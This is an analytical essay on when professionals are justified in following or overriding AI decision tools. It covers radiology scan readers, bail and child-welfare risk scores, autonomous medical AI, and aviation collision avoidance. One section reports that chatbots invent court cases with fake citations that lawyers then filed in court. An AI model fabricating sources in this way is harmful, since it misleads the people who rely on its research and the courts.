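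No radiologist can check the tool's miss rate by herself. Suppose the developer claims that the tool misses 5% of bleeds when it really misses 10%. If she sees 40 bleeds in a year, she should expect four misses instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. To count the misses, she would also have to find out what happened to the patients she sent home. A hospital that pools the results of 20 such radiologists has 800 bleeds and should expect 80 misses instead of 40, a difference that is hard to overlook.

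The hospital also has to test the tool on its own patients, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), who reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a starker example from that literature. A model for detecting eye disease in diabetics had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. The radiologist has a smaller duty, which is to ask whether the hospital ran such tests and know roughly what they found. Not knowing is a poor excuse if she could easily have found out.

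The clinician is mainly responsible for checking whether the tool suits the patient, because she has the patient's notes. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in a tool's training data even if nobody can explain its outputs. She can do this only if the developer published a description of those people and the hospital passed it on. Software can do some of the checking, for instance by rejecting scans of children if the developer tested only adults, but it cannot reject a patient because of medical history it was never given. In the earlier example of patients who had had brain surgery, a trained radiologist who glanced at the notes would have known to prefer her own reading. The check takes seconds and can reverse the decision, so she has a duty to do it in every case.

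Most people who say that a human must stay in the loop mean that the human should check the output. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians as turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI, each acting as "the final filter". But clinicians can't do all the checking. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* notes that errors may come from a model's design, the way a hospital installs it, a change in the data or the clinician's use of it. A clinician looking at one message on a screen can seldom tell which of these caused an error.

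### Whether a good record is enough

Some writers think the radiologist is justified in believing the message if the hospital has tested the tool and the patient falls within the tool's limits. Others think she also needs to know why the tool produced the message.

Durán and Jongsma defend the first view under the name of computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may trust a dose because dose-AI is reliable, although none of them can follow the calculation. A short run of good results is insufficient, because an unreliable system can also be lucky for a while. To rule out luck, they look to four indicators that Durán had earlier proposed with Nico Formanek for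 computer simulations:

- tests of the system against known solutions and against experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it;
- the history of successful and failed uses;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma argue that demanding an explanation leads to a regress. To explain an opaque algorithm, engineers usually build a second, simpler program that shows which features of the input mattered. But that program might leave out a relevant feature or group the data misleadingly, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it as well. If that reason has to be another explanation, the demand for explanations never ends. If the second program's reliability is reason enough, then reliability could also have justified her trust in the original algorithm. This is a good argument against treating explanation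 as the foundation of trust. Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether they can do without explanation altogether, since they also list transparency as a further indicator of reliability and at one point call it necessary.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends the opposing position, which he calls the Explanation View, against the Validation View. Defenders of validation often compare opaque tools with drugs, which doctors prescribe on the strength of trials even when nobody knows how they work. They also doubt the available explanations. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced an algorithm's output but doesn't show what about them mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have noticed themselves. Holm answers that text can accompany the heat map, and that a simplified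 model can still explain, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it describes no real gas exactly.

His main argument comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He takes a case from Bjerring and Busch, where an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed and lists the side effects. She will want to know why this should turn out better than a smaller operation. Her doctor can reply only that the system has an excellent record, which doesn't help them weigh the options. Holm therefore asks for an explanation where patient and doctor have to decide together, but accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify a doctor in deferring to the system.

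With that limit, the two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Durán and Jongsma also think that a justified belief is not enough to act on. In their example, a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both are putting safety first. The two sides still disagree about whether the woman with breast cancer needs an explanation of the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma think that her doctor has to explain what each treatment would mean for her, and that the system should rank suitable treatments and list their risks. Figures for how women like her fared after each operation would answer much of her question, and researchers can collect those without examining how the algorithm works. If no such figures exist, Holm's complaint stands, because neither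 she nor her doctor can say why the larger operation is better.

Holm also claims that clinicians, who must justify their reasoning, need explanations to do so. Blackman and Veerapen reply by comparing opaque tools with clinical guidelines, about half of whose recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence. Doctors use guidelines every day, weigh them against everything else they know and sometimes depart from them, and nobody accuses them of neglecting their duty. They consider this a better comparison than the popular one with MRI scanners, because radiologists understand the physics of MRI.

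The comparison shows that doctors can act responsibly on advice whose basis is thin, but not that they should be content with it, since common practice can be lax. Guidelines and tools also need to be checked differently. A guideline gives the same advice to thousands of doctors, who can read it, argue about it in journals and write to the panel that drew it up. A tool produces a new answer for each patient, which perhaps only one doctor ever sees. Somebody therefore needs to collect the tool's answers and compare them with what happened to the patients, whereas critics can check a guideline using its published text and the medical literature.

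One compromise is to make the requirement depend on the risk. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* would require tools for critical care, acute diagnosis and emergency triage to give intelligible reasons and allow an audit of each case. This rule would cover the CT tool but seems to fit it badly. Whether there is blood in a man's skull doesn't depend on his values, and his family would rather have a tool that finds more bleeds than one that describes its findings better. An explanation could still help the radiologist check the output, for instance by marking where to look again, but even that benefit is uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and use these findings to challenge the assumption that doctors given explanations will correct the errors.

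### Calling a second physician

A radiologist who disagrees with the tool can also ask another person. Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the diagnosis of the physician in charge, she must get a second opinion from another physician, but if the system agrees with her, she doesn't have to do anything more.

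Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors settle disagreements among themselves. Two physicians with the same evidence count as equals, so when they differ, each should become less confident, and the one in charge has to justify her choice. She can do so by exchanging reasons with her colleague until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. She can't do this with a system, because it doesn't respond to her reasons and its statistical associations are not the kind of reasons a colleague would give. She still has to justify rejecting its answer, so Kempt and Nagel bring in a second physician for her to argue with.

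Kempt and Nagel consider the reply that a physician who follows a very accurate machine is somewhat less responsible when it errs. They answer that the machine's accuracy doesn't release her from making a diagnosis, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. They compare her to a doctor who asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

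The analogy proves less than they want. If the colleague had been right far more often than the doctor, his note would still be strong evidence after his death, and she would be foolish to ignore it. But because he is dead, she alone must answer for using it. She is in the same position with the tool, and she can defend relying on it.

The rule's benefit depends on how independent the second physician is. In the earlier example, the tool is right on 95% of 1,000 scans and the radiologist on 90%, and they disagree on 140. Suppose a second radiologist, also right on 90%, decides every disputed scan. If her errors are independent of the others', she gets 126 of the 140 right. The tool and the first radiologist are both wrong on another five scans, which never reach her, so 19 errors remain, compared with 50 from always following the tool. But radiologists have similar training, so one is likely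 to misread a scan that another has misread. If the second radiologist misreads half of the scans that the first misreads, the rule leaves 55 errors, more than always following the tool. And if the tool is right on 99% of scans, the rule leaves about 12 errors even with an independent second reader, compared with 10 from the tool alone.

Kempt and Nagel concede that the rule sacrifices some of the speed that makes such systems attractive. In the example it requires 140 extra readings per 1,000 scans, some of them at night, when the only other radiologist may be at home asleep. A patient who may be bleeding can't wait for her. The hospital can reduce the harm from delay by assuming the worse possibility and keeping the patient under observation until someone rereads the scan. Kempt and Nagel also accept that where no doctors are available, the need for some diagnosis outweighs their concern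 about responsibility.

A second physician may also disagree with the first radiologist. If their errors are independent, she will do so on 90 of the 140 disputed scans. Sometimes one of them will point out something the other overlooked, and the exchange of reasons will work as Kempt and Nagel intend. When both have looked carefully and remain sure, a third reader could break the tie, but only by adding a vote, and the tool's output could have been counted as a vote from the start. A hospital that adopts the rule therefore needs to decide in advance how to settle such disputes, for instance by choosing the report that is safer for the patient.

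The rule is weakest when the physician and the tool agree. In a published commentary, Jongsma and Sand point out that it relies heavily on the idea that a concurring opinion should make a physician more confident. That is sound only if she reached her opinion independently. A tired radiologist who reads the tool's message before she looks at the scan will agree with it more often than she should, and under the rule nobody then checks the diagnosis. In a blog post about their paper, Kempt and Nagel address the worry that a physician could work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to her own. They suggest a system that responds only to a diagnosis she has already made, along with an appeal to professional ethics. The technical solution is better because it doesn't depend on how careful she is at the end of a shift.

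### Seeing to it that the job can be done

A second reading requires a second reader, and a radiologist can check the tool's fit only if someone has told her its limits. Van den Hoven's concept of meta-task responsibility concerns such preconditions. He builds on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who distinguishes the responsibility to bring something about from the responsibility to do no harm in the process. Van den Hoven adds that anyone with a task must make sure that conditions allow both. On his account, the radiologist has to read scans, avoid injuring patients by the way she reads them, and make sure that her software, hours and colleagues' work allow her to do both.

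Rooksby thinks this suits a person who works alone. In her example, a man who has to feed his dog must make sure that he is free on Saturday, that he knows which bus goes to the butcher's and that the butcher will have meat, though she would ask him only to take reasonable steps. In an organisation, whether one person can do their work depends mostly on what other people do. When several people take on a job together and one can't do his part, the duty to fill the gap falls on them all, and on no one in particular until they decide who should take it. Rooksby argues that the duty to ensure that everyone can work without causing harm likewise belongs first to the group, which may appoint supervisors or hire an outside assessor.

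It would also be impossible for each employee to fulfill the whole duty. Even the designers can't guarantee that a complex system is free of errors, and a user who hired an expert to look for them couldn't assess the expert's work. Rooksby adds a political difficulty. Users often can't tell whether what appears on a screen came from the software or from a person who typed it in, so a junior employee responsible for the accuracy of everything she relies on would have to investigate her own superiors.

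Rooksby's objection defeats the demand that users guarantee the conditions of their own work, but it leaves much of what van den Hoven wanted. A radiologist may notice that the tool has missed three small bleeds in the same part of the brain this month, and for some time she may be the only person who knows. Rooksby wants employees to use their calmer hours to reflect on how the system behaves and to report anything odd. She asks organisations to provide time, training and channels for reporting, such as internal ombudsmen or anonymous complaints centres. If the radiologist reports the misses and the hospital does nothing, she has done her part. The next patient's family should direct most of their anger at the hospital, though she should no longer follow the tool on such scans as if she had noticed nothing. Rooksby admits that a duty held by the group may leave no obvious person to answer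 for a disaster, so the hospital has reason to name one.

### What a review fixes and what it spoils

The organisation might respond by ordering its radiologists to review every output. Such a review can introduce errors, because a reviewer who can correct the tool can also reverse it when it was right.

In an invented example, a fairly restrained reviewer catches 40% of the tool's errors and reverses 2% of its correct outputs. If the radiologist in the earlier example simply replaced the tool's answers with her own, she would catch 90% of its errors and reverse 10% of its correct outputs. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

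| Accuracy of the tool | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

With the weakest tool, the review prevents 64 errors. With the 95% tool it prevents one, and at five minutes a case the reviewer spends 83 hours to achieve that. With the best tool she more than doubles the number of errors, although she is no less skilled than before. She has fewer errors left to find and more correct outputs to spoil. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and r the share of correct outputs she reverses, the review lowers the number of errors only if

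c × e > r × (1 − e)

With c at 40% and r at 2%, her review does as much good as harm when the tool is wrong in about 4.8% of cases, if all errors are equally serious. Below that error rate, it does more harm than good.

Real reviewers' catch rates vary. AHRQ describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. A clinician who has seen 300 correct outputs in a row is less alert when the wrong one comes. She may also reverse fewer correct outputs, so her review does less harm as well as less good, and it may amount to clicking "confirm". Hospitals need evidence of how often professionals improve on a tool by overriding it, and they should not assume the 40%.

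Errors also differ in how bad they are. Suppose again that one scan in ten shows a bleed, and that the 99% tool is equally accurate on scans with and without one. Over 10,000 scans it misses 10 bleeds. The reviewer finds four of them but wrongly dismisses about 20 real alarms, so hospitals send home 26 bleeding patients instead of 10. She would dismiss no real alarms if she reviewed only the all-clears and could add alarms but not cancel them. She would still find the four missed bleeds, but she would raise about 178 false alarms. That is worth doing if a missed bleed is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. With the 95% tool, the same review finds 20 missed bleeds and raises 171 false alarms, so it is worth doing if a missed bleed is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

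A professional has a duty to check each output if her check can be expected to improve the patient's prospects. Checking usually helps when the tool is mediocre, or when one kind of error is terrible and she can look for that kind alone. It also helps when she has information the tool lacked, such as a note about contrast dye. The check most likely to do harm is a second look at the same image by someone who is less accurate than the tool and can overrule it. If the tool is very good, she does better to check that it suits the case, search the notes for facts that bear on its output, and send doubtful cases for another scan instead of overruling the tool on a feeling.

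The family of one of the 10 patients whose bleed the 99% tool missed may learn that a review would have had a four-in-ten chance of catching it, and could reasonably ask why nobody reviewed the scan. The hospital can answer that the full review would have led it to send home 16 more bleeding patients in every 10,000, but it also has to explain why it didn't introduce the narrow review. If it considered the narrow review and judged that the false alarms outweighed the benefit, the radiologist who followed its policy has a justification.

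### When a check settles the matter

In legal research, by contrast, chatbots sometimes invent court cases, complete with names and citations, and lawyers have put them before judges. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two such matters together in *Ayinde*. In one, a claim against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had filed documents citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without looking up the cases.

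The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they must check a trainee's work. The judges also called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

A lawyer who looks up citations in a legal database catches nearly every invented case and almost never rejects a real one. In the terms of the review example, c is near 100% and r is near zero, so the check is worthwhile however accurate the chatbot is. If the chatbot invented only one citation in 100, checking 1,000 would remove about 10 invented cases and reject almost no real ones. At two minutes each, looking up all 45 of the solicitor's cases would have taken an hour and a half. The lookup works because the database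 does not depend on the chatbot and settles whether a case exists, whereas a radiologist who looks again at a scan has only her own judgment, which is less accurate than the algorithm's.

Looking up a case shows only that it exists. In the Qatar claim, many of the cases that did exist did not support what the documents said about them, or did not contain the words quoted. To find that out, a lawyer has to read and interpret the judgment, and on a difficult point of law his reading may be wrong. He still has to do it, because he is telling the court what the case decided.

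Radiologists also have quick and decisive checks, such as confirming that the name on the scan is the patient's. A tool that is right on 99% of scans gives no protection if someone has loaded the wrong man's images. A radiologist who signed such a report could not defend herself by citing the tool's record, because that record covers only how well it reads the scans it is given.

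## How the tool's track record changes the answer

When the right patient's scan is on the screen, the radiologist can defend following the tool by citing its record, but the defence is only as strong as that record. In the running example, a radiologist who is right on 90% of scans should override a tool that is right on 95% only if the evidence about the case is more than 2.1 times as likely when the tool is wrong as when it is right. This threshold changes with the tool's accuracy. The table divides 1,000 scans in the same way for four tools, still assuming that her errors are independent of theirs.

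| Accuracy of the tool | Disagreements | Tool right | Radiologist right | Evidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 80 | 180 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 1 to 1 |
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 9 | 11 to 1 |

With the 80% tool, the threshold is below one, so she should override it even when the evidence about the case slightly favours the tool. She needs a reason to follow it. For example, she might know that she often mistakes harmless calcium deposits for blood. Seeing such a deposit would justify following the tool if deposits are more than 2.25 times as common in the disagreements where the tool is right as in those where it is wrong. If she knows the tool's record, follows it without such a reason and misses a bleed, she deserves more blame than a colleague who misses one without a tool, because she gave up a more reliable reading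 for a less reliable one. To defend an override, she only needs to show that she read the scan carefully.

The 90% tool's record is no better or worse than hers, so any relevant evidence should decide whether she follows it. If there is none, following and overriding the tool carry equal risk and deserve equal blame. If she wrongly sent a patient home, the family could fairly ask why she didn't get a second reading first.

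She needs a reason to override the 95% tool, but an ordinary one is enough, such as the blur that was three times as common when the tool was wrong. A reason of that strength is too weak to override the 99% tool. The same is true for the patient who received contrast dye before a scan that only the tool flagged. With the 95% tool, knowing about the dye lowered the chance of a bleed from 19% to about 2%, and she could justify reporting none. With the 99% tool, it lowers the chance only from 55% to 11%. She would find it hard to justify sending him home, although the scan, the notes and her reasoning about the dye are the same. If she instead follows the 99% tool's all-clear against her own reading, she accepts a 1% risk of missing a bleed.

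These thresholds apply when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should report the blood she sees even if the 99% tool detects none.

The thresholds also depend on the doctor's own record. A specialist who is right on 98% of scans has a threshold of about 0.39, so she should override the 95% tool unless the evidence clearly favours it. An emergency doctor who is right on 75% has a threshold of about 6.3. Given the same scan and the same message, the specialist could be right to override the tool and the emergency doctor right to follow it.

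### What a record has to contain

Suppose the developer tested the tool on 300 scans that showed a bleed, and it found all 300. A tool that misses 1% of bleeds would still have about a 5% chance of finding 300 in a row, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, the test can't rule out a miss rate of about 1%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate after n cases without a failure could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 bleeds without a miss. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, that means testing about 30,000 scans.

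A correct overall accuracy figure can still mislead if the tool does worse on some cases than others. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of all scans but on only 80% of those from patients who have had brain surgery, which make up a tenth of the total. In 1,000 scans it makes 50 errors, 20 of them on the 100 scans from these patients, so it is right on about 96.7% of the rest. The radiologist's threshold is 0.44 for patients who have had brain surgery and about 3.2 for everyone else. The 2.1 that she would work out from the overall figure is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

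A test can easily fail to reveal that a tool misses a fifth of the bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery. A test of 1,000 scans would include only about ten such bleeds. More than a third of the time, the tool would miss one or none of them, and the developer would see nothing unusual.

If the same software is used at a hospital that specialises in brain surgery, where these patients make up 40% of the total, it is right on 90% of scans. It is then no longer better than the radiologist.

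Time can have the same effect, and so can a fault in the data the tool receives. To support her defence, a record therefore has to identify the software version, the hospital and the dates. It has to give the numbers of bleeds and clear scans behind each figure, with separate results for the kinds of patient she sees. It also has to explain how the testers established what each scan showed, because treating radiologists' own reports as the truth, as the German study mostly did, favours the radiologists.

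A count of past disagreements would be more useful to her than any of these. If the hospital followed up 140 disputed scans and found that the tool was right on 95, she could calculate the threshold of 2.1 directly from those results (95/45), without assuming that her errors and the tool's are independent.

### How well professionals override

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool trained on reports from 2010 to 2014 has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. After the launch, the county found that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families, which made some scores too high and others too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and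 compare them with the workers' decisions.

If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home high enough, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those labelled only because of the fault. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

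A drop from 66% to 57% is modest. Workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports, though some may have deserved it for reasons the score leaves out. But they were right to depart from the tool more often when it was wrong. They could hear the call and look up the county's records, including correct versions of data that had reached the tool with errors, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both this information and this experience helped, but their retrospective study could not test this, and they wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. A worker who accepted a low score while the family's history was open on her other screen could not defend herself by citing the tool's track record, because that history should have made her doubt the score.

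Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city did much worse. They see scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

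Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers could not count the bad overrides directly. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge had a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases showed roughly how defendants in general behave when free. From this the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the tool alone had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge counted as a worse predictor merely for being more lenient than the tool.

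The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and in similar cases, but they acted on different information. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the better judges gave more weight to facts the tool did not consider, such as drug use and the ability to pay bail. The worse judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing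 the case of an unrelated defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that underperforming judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misconduct.

A judge may see an out-of-state address as a plain fact that the table has overlooked, like Professor Glotz's broken leg. Whether the address is such a fact depends on how often judges who act on it turn out to be right. She cannot learn this from her own cases, because she never finds out what the people she detained would have done. So she deserves little blame for overriding the table on such grounds if the court has never measured her results. But if the court has shown her that her overrides do worse than chance and she carries on as before, her sincerity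 is no longer much of an excuse.

The tool does not always do better than the professional. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment before some bail hearings but not others. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce errors. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judge, particularly by recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results mainly to illustrate their method.

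The two studies examine different tools in different places and make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the tool release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county used them, including the point at which the tool starts to recommend bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. If the interim results hold, a judge in Dane County could cite them to defend overriding a harsh recommendation. Most judges in the other city could cite nothing similar, and if their court published Angelova and colleagues' results, they would have to explain why they thought they were among the 10%.

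A judge may agree with a recommendation without having weighed it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. So the fact that professionals often follow a tool does not show that they have judged it reliable, and a professional who wants credit for sound deference needs evidence beyond her agreement.

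### AI alone against AI with a supervisor

If most overrides make results worse, it might be better to have no supervisor. In August 2026, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that medicine may soon reach that point. They think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

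epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Collaboration improved results when people were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. In one comparison, the language model GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors using it had 76%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

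One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Another is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models a third, in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so a person may do worse with an excellent algorithm than with a mediocre one. An expert who rejects good advice should defer more, but one who has stopped paying attention should check the advice more closely.

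The evidence has several weaknesses as a track record. Most of it comes from simulated cases, and some comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one that Medical Economics describes, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A study that Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department and found a smaller gap. OpenAI's model o1-preview reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of them, and two attending doctors did so in 55% and 50%. This study also compared AI alone with doctors alone, so it does not show what a supervising doctor would have added.

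A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the writers set it aside because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Epocrates points out that newer models have since replaced GPT-4 as well. The writers expect newer models to be better, and they may well be right. But a doctor deciding whether to override the tool needs the track record of the version she is using, and developers have often replaced a model by the time researchers publish its record.

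Two of the four writers have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In another essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses that he has also backed a primary-care company that his son helped to found, where AI assistants work under doctors' supervision, so his interests are not only in AI that works alone. These interests don't make the cited figures wrong, but they are a reason to check which studies the writers left out.

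Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts much of Emanuel and Baker-Butler's case. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has collected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he says they neglect what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. He had also cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms, whereas real patients would describe their own. They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which doctors could see the AI's treatment recommendations and still made worse ones. Real visits are better evidence than a simulation,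 but some of the doctors may not have read the recommendations, so the study does not show how much of the loss came from overriding good advice and how much from never looking at it.

Another critic, Ranji, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that better performance on a task does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The model assisted clinicians, so the trial does not refute a claim about AI working alone. But it does show that a tool's track record needs to include patient outcomes as well as scores on paperwork or reasoning.

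Other critics rely on authority or experience. In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. That is true, but it leaves open who should have the last word on the test. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson recalls patients in a neurological intensive care unit whose scans and scores suggested no change. She acted on her instinct that something was wrong, and each time the outcome would otherwise have been different. She describes only cases in which her instinct was right. Meehl's test would also include the times when she had the same feeling and nothing was wrong, and the times when she felt nothing and a patient got worse.

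The writers make an exception for radiology, which they think works best when doctors and AI collaborate, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Many real tools for reading head scans may therefore belong in the 90% row of the table, where a radiologist deserves no less blame for following the tool than for overriding it.

On tasks where AI becomes clearly better than doctors, a doctor who overrides it without specific evidence will be harder to excuse. But a doctor whose employer has told her to check every output is only doing her job, even if she occasionally reverses a correct one despite taking care. If her checks harm patients on average, the people at fault are those who know this and still require them. They could change her duties, as rule-makers have changed people's duties in aviation and on British roads.

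### Two cases in which rules changed the job

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, in an emergency, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended, while the cargo crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

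German investigators found that the international rules on conflicts between TCAS and controllers were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under its procedures, once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. The controller resumes that responsibility after the emergency.

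The new rule lowered blame for following the collision-avoidance system TCAS and raised it for overriding, even though the system itself had not become more accurate. A crew that obeyed the controller over TCAS in 2002 could say that its guidance was unclear, but a crew that did so today could not.

Accuracy is only part of the reason for the rule. TCAS keeps two planes apart by sending them in opposite directions, so its instruction to one crew is safe only if the other crew does not do the reverse of what it was told. The cargo crew followed their instruction and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. A radiologist who overrides a tool does not make it less accurate for the next patient, but when people have to act together, each override can make the tool less reliable for everyone. That is a reason to give individuals less discretion than the tool's accuracy alone would justify.

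Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety standard is at least that of careful and competent human drivers. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer to the regulator for how the car drives.

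The user must still have insurance, keep the car roadworthy and be fit to take over if the car signals him to. If he ignores the signal, he loses his immunity when the time allowed for taking over runs out. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Whether reliability is enough

Suppose two cars run the same software and have the same accident record, but the government has authorised only one of them. Each hits a cyclist while the person in the driving seat is looking out of the side window. The person in the authorised car had no duty to watch the road, but the person in the other car did and neglected it, even though the software he trusted was just as reliable.

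The driver might protest that the car drives better than he does. Emanuel and Baker-Butler make a similar argument about doctors, likening having them supervise AI to letting people drive when driverless cars would kill fewer. If the driver is right, his inattention may have added very little risk, which should reduce his blame somewhat. But he was not entitled to decide alone that nobody would watch the road, because other road users were relying on him to watch and no company had agreed to take responsibility in his place.

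A radiologist who uses the 99% tool is in the same position if she stops reading scans. The tool's record gives her an excellent reason to defer when she has read the scan and disagrees but has no special evidence. If she misses a bleed by deferring in such a case, she deserves little or no blame, even if her job description hasn't changed. But the record doesn't permit her to stop reading scans, because the hospital still relies on her to notice the dye in the notes or another patient's name on the images. Reliability alone can therefore reduce her blame for a particular decision, but she has to answer for the whole report until someone with the authority to reassign part of it gives that part to someone else.

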